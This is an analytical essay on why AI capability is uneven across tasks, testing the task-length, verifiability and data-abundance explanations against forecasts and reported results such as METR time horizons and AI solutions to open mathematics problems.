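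In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. He acknowledged that GPT-5 fell far short of that. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run, and he expected future doublings to take about 170 days. Over the 470 days between GPT-5's release and METR's November 2026 update, 170-day doublings would turn GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes into 15.5 hours, well below 27 hours. His estimated 135-day pace for 2025 would have given 25.5 hours.

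Whether Greenblatt was right depends on which estimate of GPT-5's horizon we start from. The forecast looks like a clear miss under the earlier estimate, but METR has since revised the horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes. From there, 170-day doublings lead to about 24 hours, which is close to the reported result.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra 2026) provides a baseline. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gave a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She noted that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Within about a month, after Opus 4.6 appeared, she concluded that she had guessed too low, but as of November her original median looks rather good. By January 2026, a forecast of around 27 hours was roughly what an informed person expected, though it would have been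 risky in March 2025, when the established trend pointed to 7 hours.

A riskier forecast is still open. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. There is no sign of a slowdown yet. By the end of 2027, the best horizon would reach about 330 hours at the current pace, or about 100 hours at the old seven-month doubling time. That difference should be easy to detect if METR can still measure horizons that long.

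None of these forecasts depends on the task-length explanation. A forecaster who thought data or commercial effort explained all of the unevenness could have drawn the same line through the same points.

### How exact the figures are

The 27-hour figure also comes from a different set of tasks than the one-hour figure. METR needed new tasks because few remained that models failed. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If the new tasks are easier or harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, the change of tasks affects the apparent growth since 2025. Growth from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the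 3.6 months METR reports, though a trend fitted to many models need not match a line between two points.

Changing the tasks can substantially change the estimates. In an earlier revision, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed.

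The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The new suite narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours, which is still very wide.

A few tasks can change the estimate for a top model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if we leave out the tasks METR has made public. With the lower figure, Schrittwieser's forecast narrowly misses for this model instead of coming true early. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning problems of a type that Opus 4.6 is very good at.

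The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed people were unusually fast or slow, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A mistake that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope.

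A doubling of the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI, instead of assuming a straight line. The relation was close to METR's straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the flat range, the time a task takes a person is almost no help in predicting whether an AI can do it.

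### Equal lengths, unequal difficulty

A claim about pace and a claim about unevenness are easy to confuse because both use time horizons. We can separate them by writing the horizon in each domain $d$ at time $T$ as

$$\log_2 h_d(T) = a_d + \frac{T}{D_d}$$

where $a_d$ is the level of the domain at the starting date and $D_d$ is its doubling time. METR's trend is an estimate of $D$ for software. If task length explains why AI is good at some tasks and poor at others, then $a_d$ must be about the same everywhere. A half-hour task in a web browser should be about as hard for AI as a half-hour task in programming. If it isn't, something other than length must account for the difference.

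METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides the best test so far. METR used published AI scores on nine existing benchmarks, along with records or estimates of how long the tasks take people. It also included Tesla's driver-assistance system, using a different method. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed the same $\beta$ as for its own tasks and solved for the horizon that would produce that score.

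Science questions, competition mathematics and programming had fairly similar horizons, of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer by sight or navigating websites were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes if the programming horizon is 100 minutes. The estimates are rough, but an error in the assumed $\beta$ would have to be enormous to close that gap. On a plain reading of the task-length explanation, this is a failed prediction.

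On some benchmarks, length barely mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than a question about a short one. A person can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long the question takes a human. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison because a horizon isn't very meaningful where success doesn't fall with length. That is sensible for measuring horizons, but it makes the comparison favor the task-length explanation, because it includes only domains where length already predicted difficulty.

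Short tasks that AI fails are simpler evidence against the explanation. According to the January 2026 note for METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, when the best models had software horizons of hours. GPT-6 Astra's badly chosen output limit in Epoch AI's trial is another example, because a colleague would have needed little time to make that choice. According to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models do worse on "messier" software tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. Messier tasks have features such as a changing environment or limited resources.

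Defenders of time horizons can reasonably reply that the growth rates are similar even though the levels differ. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons in METR's comparison, and METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold gap amounts to a lag of less than two years. On this view, AI will become good at the tasks it is now oddly bad at, only a little later than at other tasks.

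On this view, $D$ is shared while $a_d$ varies. That is a useful, testable claim about the future. If computer use was two years behind in March 2025, then by about March 2027 the best models should have a horizon of about an hour on computer tasks, as they did on software in March 2025. Testing this would require timing people on long computer tasks, since the jump in OSWorld scores during 2025 came on short ones. But the reply doesn't explain the unevenness, which now lies entirely in $a_d$. Task length doesn't explain why computer use started two years behind, or why coffee is further back still. METR guesses that computer use lags because of poor tooling, as OSWorld attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

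The growth rates may not be very similar, either. Doubling times among the intellectual benchmarks ranged from two to six months, which means anywhere from 64-fold to fourfold growth in a year. Tesla's system took about 20 months per doubling. METR also warns that people tend to build benchmarks for skills on which they expect progress soon, so slow domains may be missing from the sample. Nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are mostly absent.

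Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with data from real work inside AI companies. He converted models' general capability scores into METR-style horizons at 80% reliability. The results were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The exact multiples deserve little weight because they compare converted scores with measured horizons, and four months is a short time in which to judge a trend. But all of this work is research at AI companies, which is close to the kind of work METR tests. If both the level and the growth rate can differ this much between tidy tasks and everyday ones, the reply based on similar growth rates is somewhat doubtful even for this kind of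 work.

### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

None of this explains why longer tasks should be harder in the first place. If a model can do one day's work, why can't it just do that twice? The philosopher Toby Ord offers about the simplest answer there could be. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then

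$$p(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $h$, the time horizon, works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, a model with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

METR's curve has two adjustable quantities for each model and Ord's has one, so Ord's forbids more. Once we know the 50% horizon, every other horizon follows from it. The 80% horizon has to be

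$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the two curves are close on short tasks and far apart on long ones:

| Task length | METR's curve (β = 0.87) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
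| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord claimed only that the data gave no good reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error. Later models are further from the ratio expected under a constant rate. When GPT-5 was released, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which makes the ratio 0.18. For Opus 4.6, the ratio was about 0.1.

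These ratios are a weaker test than they look. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, and a few failures on very easy tasks can shift that curve a lot. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2, bringing the ratio back above 0.2. But the model did fail some of those easy tasks, which is also hard for Ord to explain, because a model with a half-life of 12 hours should fail a 15-minute task only 1.4% of the time.

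METR has also tried a more flexible relative of Ord's model, called a Weibull curve:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the time scale. When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's model. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 corresponds to a $k$ of about two-thirds. On tasks held back from the fitting, the Weibull curve predicted success about as well as METR's usual curve, though a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. So the idea of accumulating failures is still viable, but in this form it no longer makes its most specific prediction, a fixed ratio of one-third.

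The result hardest to reconcile with a constant failure rate comes from repeated attempts at the same task. METR looked at GPT-5's record on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips at a steady rate caused its failures, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results, because six attempts at even odds have only a 1 in 64 chance of all succeeding. Ord partly anticipated this, noting in a footnote that some tasks may carry a higher risk per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make the overall failure rate appear to fall with length. He may well be right, but then tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, even within software.

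## Ease of checking: what the verifiability explanation commits to

When two tasks take a person equally long but AI is much better at one, the verifiability explanation attributes the difference to how easily a machine can check the answers. The researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy put forward its best-known versions in 2025, and Wei drew a bold prediction from it.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

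Wei's July 2025 argument starts from the observation that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it takes years to learn whether it is good for people.

From this he derived "verifier's law", which has two parts. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

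1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The checker can rank solutions to a single problem, and not only pass or fail them.

His main reason is that a model learns most when it can make many attempts and each one produces a clear signal. His favorite example is Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One problem it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size, has all five properties.

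Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, asks whether an AI can practise the task. It can if the task is resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). He compares this with 1980s computers, which took over work that people could specify as rules, such as bookkeeping. His conditions overlap heavily with Wei's, except that he requires a fresh start and not a ranking. The fresh start matters for a task like a merger negotiation, where the outcome is clear as soon as the talks end but nobody can hold the same talks ten thousand times.

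Wei supports his law with the history of AI benchmarks, most of which were easy to check and have since been solved. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens his evidence quite a bit, because if researchers rarely build tests for hard-to-check work, the record will show AI mastering checkable tasks no matter how well it does on other work.

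### Faster, first, or all of them

The explanation can mean at least three things:

- **Faster:** AI improves more quickly at checkable tasks than at others.
- **First:** AI masters checkable tasks before comparable tasks that are hard to check.
- **All:** AI will solve every checkable task that has a solution.

Karpathy writes that checkable tasks "progress rapidly" while creative and strategic work lags, but he gives no dates or amounts, so he commits himself only to a difference in speed. In the first part of his law, Wei calls ease of training "proportional" to verifiability. He has no unit for either, so "proportional" can only mean that more verifiable tasks are easier to train for.

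AI can improve faster on checkable tasks without mastering them first. Suppose it scores 20 out of 100 on a checkable task and gains 30 points a year, while on a hard-to-check task it scores 60 and gains 10. It will reach 70 on the hard-to-check task after one year and on the checkable task after 20 months. But it will reach 90 on the checkable task after 28 months and on the hard-to-check task after three years. Which task it masters first therefore depends on what score counts as mastery. Something like this has happened. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. Those models already wrote fluent prose, which is much harder to score than a multiplication.

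The claim that AI will solve "all" checkable problems is the boldest of the three, but it doesn't predict the order in which AI will master different tasks. It would still be true if AI wrote great novels next year and didn't solve the last checkable problem until 2035.

### What "solvable" and "few years" let through

Wei's boldest claim is that he believes any solvable problem with the five properties will be solved "in the next few years". This is hard to refute, even though a single unsolved problem would be enough, because "solvable" and "few years" are imprecise.

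One problem on Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, is to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, and it can rank failed attempts by how many pairs pass. The problem therefore has all five properties, but when Epoch AI chose it, nobody knew whether such a grid exists. If AI systems searched for ten years and found nothing, a defender of Wei could say that the problem had never been solvable, unless someone proved that such a grid exists.

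Knowing that a solution exists doesn't settle whether a problem counts as "solvable". A computer can test a guess at a long encryption key instantly, but trying every key would take far longer than the age of the universe. An almost correct key looks no better than a completely wrong one, so this case lacks Wei's fifth property and he can exclude it. But requiring that property also excludes most famous problems in mathematics, because there is usually no automatic way to rank two failed proofs. On a strict reading, Wei's dated prediction therefore hardly applies to mathematics, the field people most often cite in its favor.

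"The next few years" could end in 2027 or in 2030. Wei has given dates for particular tasks elsewhere, but not for this prediction. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The release had no results for the other problems, more than 3,600 of them. Those failures are not evidence against Wei, who can reply that the few years aren't over.

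### Checkers built after the fact

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, a machine can mark a competition problem, and with a good set of tests, it can mark a programming exercise. This is useful for people who train AI but a problem for forecasters, because the explanation depends on how easy a task is to check, which can change between the prediction and the result.

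Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which AI models certify whether the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. Mathematicians and programmers already use machine checks, and he thinks the practice will spread to all other knowledge work as models get better at judging correctness. *Rethinking verifiability* adds that an AI agent can build its own checks as it works, such as checks on parts of a larger problem.

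If AI is excellent at business strategy in 2028, a proponent of the verifiability explanation can say that somebody had built a good enough checker by then. If AI is still poor at it, the proponent can say that nobody had, so the explanation fits both outcomes.

Knowing the dates would resolve most of this. The explanation deserves credit if performance on some kind of work climbs soon after a checker for it appears, but not if performance climbs first.

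Research mathematics shows how much a checker can change. Lean is a program that verifies proofs, provided that someone has translated every step into its formal language. AI can now do much of the translation, and in November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported that this is changing the field. Here is one way to apply Wei's five properties to a long proof before and after translation, with two other tasks for comparison:

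| Property | Hadamard matrix | Long proof on paper | Same proof in Lean | A new test of AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Fast check | yes | no | yes | no |
| Many checks at once | yes | no | yes | no |
| Check tracks quality | yes | mostly | yes | partly |
| Ranks failed attempts | yes | no | no | partly |

Even with Lean, people have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This is easy for some results. For example, OpenAI's release included a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, cannot lie in a certain region. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function.

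Only 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model produced more than half of them before anyone had a complete machine check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without one could have problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The verifiability explanation holds only if a checker guided the model's work, or at least its training. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a checker guided the work or only certified it at the end.

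### A version that could fail

Wei's sentence needs an end date, a fixed list and checkers that already exist. Here is one possible version:

> By the end of July 2028, AI systems will have solved at least three-quarters of the problems on Epoch AI's list that were still open at the end of 2026, as judged by checking programs Epoch AI had already written. METR's staff will still be rejecting more than half of the tests of AI ability that AI systems design for them then.

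July 2028 is three years after Wei wrote, which is a fair reading of "few". "Three-quarters" replaces "any solvable" because a few of the problems may have no solution, and the test shouldn't depend on agreeing which ones. Epoch AI wrote its checking programs before anyone had a solution, so the programs can't be adjusted to suit one. The second sentence adds a comparison with hard-to-check work because general progress in AI alone could make the first sentence come true.

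The choice of 75% is arbitrary. OpenAI's October run produced results on 9% of the problems it tried, whereas an earlier announcement reported 45%, so informed people would probably disagree about whether 75% is likely on Epoch AI's list. That disagreement makes 75% a better test than a figure everyone expects.

A comparison within mathematics would be cleaner still. The website Left to Solve collects 57,410 open problems for people to work on with AI agents, and so far 1,939 of them have formal statements in Lean. If ready-made checkers matter, AI should solve those 1,939 at a higher rate than similar problems among the other 55,471. Both groups come from the same literature and interest the same companies. People may have translated the easier problems first, which would bias the comparison, and it will stop working once agents can reliably write the formal statements themselves.

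### Two forecasts from early 2025

In *2025: A Look Ahead*, the policy writer Dean Ball gave about a 25% chance that an AI system would "solve or meaningfully advance" an unsolved mathematics problem by the end of 2025. His reason was close to the verifiability explanation: in mathematics, computer science and machine learning, people can test new ideas on a computer without waiting for laboratory experiments.

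As worded, the event probably happened. According to Wei, AlphaEvolve had produced several mathematical advances by July 2025. But "meaningfully" is vague. AlphaEvolve improved solutions to problems that people had set up with an automatic score, and a strict judge might not count a small improvement such as a slightly smaller hexagon. AI also solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI, which noted these solutions in early 2026, asked whether the problems were significant and how hard anyone had tried to solve them. Some of the solutions may also have come after Ball's deadline.

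Whether or not the advance happened, the outcome would have been weak evidence for or against the explanation. Ball thought it probably wouldn't happen, but his reasoning was also consistent with it happening. His prediction of "much quicker" progress in those three fields than in sciences that depend on experiments is a better test. He also expected models to be among the top 1% of people at mathematics and coding by the end of the year. This looks right for mathematics, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. But he made the forecast just after OpenAI had announced o3's results, so it wasn't very risky.

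Thane Ruthenis used similar reasoning to predict much less progress. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, wrote in March 2025 that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He thought tricks such as having one AI grade another might bring a one-off improvement. He made several more specific predictions as well:

| Expectation in March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
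|---|---|
| FrontierMath would "mostly" likely be beaten by the end of 2025 | Wrong: the best score was 40.7% |
| Longer reasoning would not lead to mathematics being "solved" | True if "solved" means all of it, but hard to defend in spirit |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own would prove misleading | Wrong for mathematics |
| Gains would not spread meaningfully beyond checkable domains | Unclear |

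The third row is the clearest failure. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that by July AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set of a given size can be exactly one unit apart. Ruthenis set no deadline for this prediction, so a discovery that holds up contradicts it at any date.

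The fourth row matters most for the verifiability explanation, but the word "meaningfully" makes it almost impossible to resolve. To his credit, Ruthenis did what few forecasters do and said in advance what might prove him wrong: if mathematics were solved, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. But he didn't say what "solved" meant, so someone who wanted to keep the bear case could point to the thousands of problems still open.

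Ruthenis and Wei agree that AI does best where checking is easy, but they expected very different things, partly because Ruthenis did not think all of mathematics was easy to check. He doubted that faster testing of conjectures would transform even the "hard" domains, because he didn't consider that kind of advance easy to verify. So the verifiability explanation makes no firm prediction about research mathematics until its proponents say which parts of mathematics count as easy to check.

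### Mathematics as the main test

Mathematics is still the best test available, because the results are dramatic and a few people made predictions beforehand. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's internal models on 20 November.

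Ranking problems by mentions avoids having to judge which ones are important, but it measures fame, and famous problems aren't always hard or deep. If the mentions include papers from 2026, solving a problem would also raise its rank. The general picture doesn't depend on this method, though. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, as judged by AI models comparing them in pairs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone covered 90 of the problems on that list.

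A more serious limit is that both lists contain only exactly stated problems. Mathematicians also look for good definitions and decide which questions are worth asking, and nobody can list that work as problems to be marked solved. The count therefore shows AI doing extremely well at checkable mathematics but provides no comparison with mathematics that is harder to check.

How unlikely these results looked beforehand depends heavily on the date and wording of the forecast. Early in 2026 Epoch AI already thought it likely that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved, so by then it was not risky to forecast some success, but it would have been risky to forecast 32 in half a year. Even mathematicians who follow AI were unprepared for what happened in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought the result on the zeta function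 was "complete science fiction". No statement by Wei, Karpathy or Ball gave a number near 32, so the explanation gets credit for predicting the direction of progress but not its scale.

The direction does count against some rival explanations. Famous open problems have resisted experts for decades, while METR put the best public model's time horizon at 27 hours, so on a plain reading the task-length explanation implied that these problems would be solved very late. A defender could reply that the right proof might take an expert only days once the key idea is known, but nobody can measure that before the proof exists. The tacit-knowledge explanation also implied late success, if a mathematician's feel for a promising approach matters as much as mathematicians tend to think.

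The data explanation is harder to assess. Ruthenis suggested that models succeed on problems whose solutions are in their training data, plus a small neighborhood around each one. Solutions to open problems can't be in the training data, so this version did badly. A weaker version survives, because the training data can still contain the methods needed to solve them. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised his own trick, from two earlier papers, in OpenAI's solutions to two quite unrelated problems. He called the solutions deeply creative, though the material for them had already been published.

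The commercial-effort explanation also predicted success in mathematics. AI companies chose to work on mathematics partly because it is easy to check, so the two explanations are nearly impossible to separate on this evidence.

Mathematics also allows a finer test. A counterexample is often easier to check than a general proof, because it needs only one object that lacks the claimed property. If small differences in ease of checking mattered, counterexamples should make up a larger share of AI's results than of people's. But among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they were about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release they were 21%. A proponent can answer that Lean makes a general proof just as easy to check as a counterexample, which is reasonable for the 42% with complete Lean proofs. For the rest, the result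 suggests that once a task is checkable enough, making it easier to check gains little. That would be a problem for Wei's "proportional", though not for "first" or "all".

### The work that should lag

If ease of checking explains uneven AI capability, AI must succeed at tasks that are easy to check and also do worse, or at least improve more slowly, at tasks that are hard to check.

Kinniment and colleagues included some judgment-heavy tasks in METR's November update partly for this reason. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Public models often complete day-long checkable tasks, so performance on hard-to-check work is clearly behind performance on checkable work.

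Models are getting better at designing tests, however. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at this, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". This rules out the most pessimistic form of the explanation, in which models make no progress without an automatic check. It also fits poorly with the one-off improvement Ruthenis describes, although a single step on a coarse scale could be a one-off.

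Karpathy's version allows for the improvement. He writes that progress on tasks without a check has to come from imitation or from generalization, meaning that what a model learns on checkable tasks happens to help elsewhere. This is sensible, but unless someone says how much generalization to expect, the explanation can fit either outcome. If generalization is weak, judgment lags and the explanation looks right, but if it is strong and judgment keeps up, proponents can still credit training on checkable tasks.

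METR's results can't yet show whether the gap is growing, as "faster" implies. Nobody knows whether moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is more or less progress than a year's growth in the time horizon. There are only a few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is much harder to study and especially to quantify. This difficulty follows from the explanation, since tasks that are hard for a machine to check are also hard for researchers to score.

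Researchers could improve on current practice by having experts grade AI and human work on the same judgment tasks every six months, without telling them which is which, and recording how often they prefer the AI's work. If that share reached one half while most of Epoch AI's machine-checkable problems were still unsolved, the result would count against the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first, and proponents would have trouble blaming it on a missing checker.

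## Data abundance: predictions from how much has been recorded

A model practising against a checker learns little until some of its attempts succeed, so it needs a reasonable starting point. According to the data-abundance explanation, recorded examples provide that starting point. Anyone can count web pages or code files, so this explanation should be easier to test than the one based on ease of checking. But AI companies can pay people to record more examples, which complicates the test.

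### Existing data and commissioned data

The explanation has two versions. In the existing-data version, AI should be best at tasks people have already recorded in large amounts for their own reasons, in web pages, books and open-source code. The commissioned-data version also includes material that companies can order. Examples are recordings of professionals at work, synthetic data (examples that AI models write) and practice environments, which are software copies of a workplace where a model can attempt a task and receive a score.

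A forecaster can measure existing data before the result is known. Someone who counts German and Fijian web pages in January, and predicts that AI will translate German better than Fijian in December, can't revise the count afterwards. That prediction is safe, but the same method can produce risky ones.

Data abundance is harder to test as an explanation when it includes commissioned data. A company can order recordings of almost any job, so this version predicts success wherever somebody pays. A proponent can say that companies bought enough data for any task AI masters and haven't yet bought enough for any it doesn't, which makes the explanation hard to distinguish from one based on commercial effort. Testing it would require proponents to say how much data a task needs and companies to disclose how much they have.

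### What the proponents committed themselves to

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) combines data with evolution to explain Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier for machines than perception. Erdil argues that genes can't contain a person's skills directly, because the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes while the brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes. Evolution could only improve how the brain learns, and it had the most time and the strongest selection pressure to do so for seeing and moving. AI learns such tasks less efficiently than the brain, but it can make up for this with more data. Erdil therefore expects AI to master a task earlier if evolution has done little to prepare people for it, and if AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The comparison with a human lifetime is useful because it defines "abundant"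 data independently of whether AI masters the task.

He lists four kinds of work that AI should automate relatively early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art such as novels and music, and parts of senior management. AI should automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later, but he gives no dates for either group.

Existing data are abundant for only two of the four. For research, Erdil calls the lack of good data the "only roadblock" and thinks that paid human work and synthetic data can probably get around it. For management, he expects the shortage to be particularly severe. AI has since done extremely well at research mathematics, so he was right about that when many people weren't. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts his view with an influential economics paper that treated a need for scientific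 skills as protection against language models. But this success is little evidence for predicting from existing data, because he expected it despite the shortage. Novels are a better test of such predictions. Erdil says that data are abundant there, so it would count against him if AI automated plumbing before it could write good novels.

By May 2025 Erdil had co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that free internet data were enough for language but "not for getting models to become reliable, competent agents". They compare the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough computing power. They propose that a model first learn from recordings of professionals, so that it succeeds at least sometimes, and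 then practise in environments much richer than those of 2025.

If they are right, training on internet data alone will not produce a reliable AI software engineer. They also call the narrowness of current models "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem", so narrow models trained in rich and varied environments would count against their view. But they don't say how rich the environments must be or when broader models should appear, and their company sells such environments. Their prediction that software engineering will be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs that AI automates may well be true, since individual tasks may go early and the whole profession late, but it would be hard to refute.

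Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 that it was "sufficiently easy to collect data on all of these different jobs" that people should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years. He said this would hold even if AI progress stalled and somebody had to feed the model every task by hand. His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data".

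The deadline is therefore May 2030. If companies have collected large amounts of data on ordinary office tasks by then and AI still can't do those tasks, Bricken will have been wrong, although a defender could use Douglas's proviso to say the data were of the wrong kind. Success would also be hard to interpret, because Bricken claimed that data would be enough with the methods of 2025, and methods have improved since. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance computer work, compared with 17.9% for the previous version. The gain is encouraging for the forecast, but either better data or better methods could have produced it.

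Researchers could run a cleaner test before 2030 by taking an openly available model from spring 2025, training it with the methods of that time on a few thousand recorded hours of one office job, and seeing whether it can do the job. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, would expect it to fall short. Patel (2025) thought that if progress stalled, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear even with more data, because models don't keep learning from their work as employees do.

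Douglas and Erdil disagree about why robots lag behind other AI. Douglas called Moravec's paradox "a little bit fake" and attributed the lag mainly to a lack of data. Programmers share their code on GitHub, but nothing comparable records people's everyday movements. He thinks that if somebody recorded the movements of a reasonable fraction of humanity, robotics would be on track to be solved as fast as software engineering. On Erdil's account, robots should still lag even with that data, because people start with an advantage in movement that they don't have in programming. A large enough collection of movement data could settle the disagreement, if its owner published its size before testing robots trained on it.

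| Claim | What would count against it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil: research, software and novels before mechanics and surgery | AI automates the manual jobs first | none |
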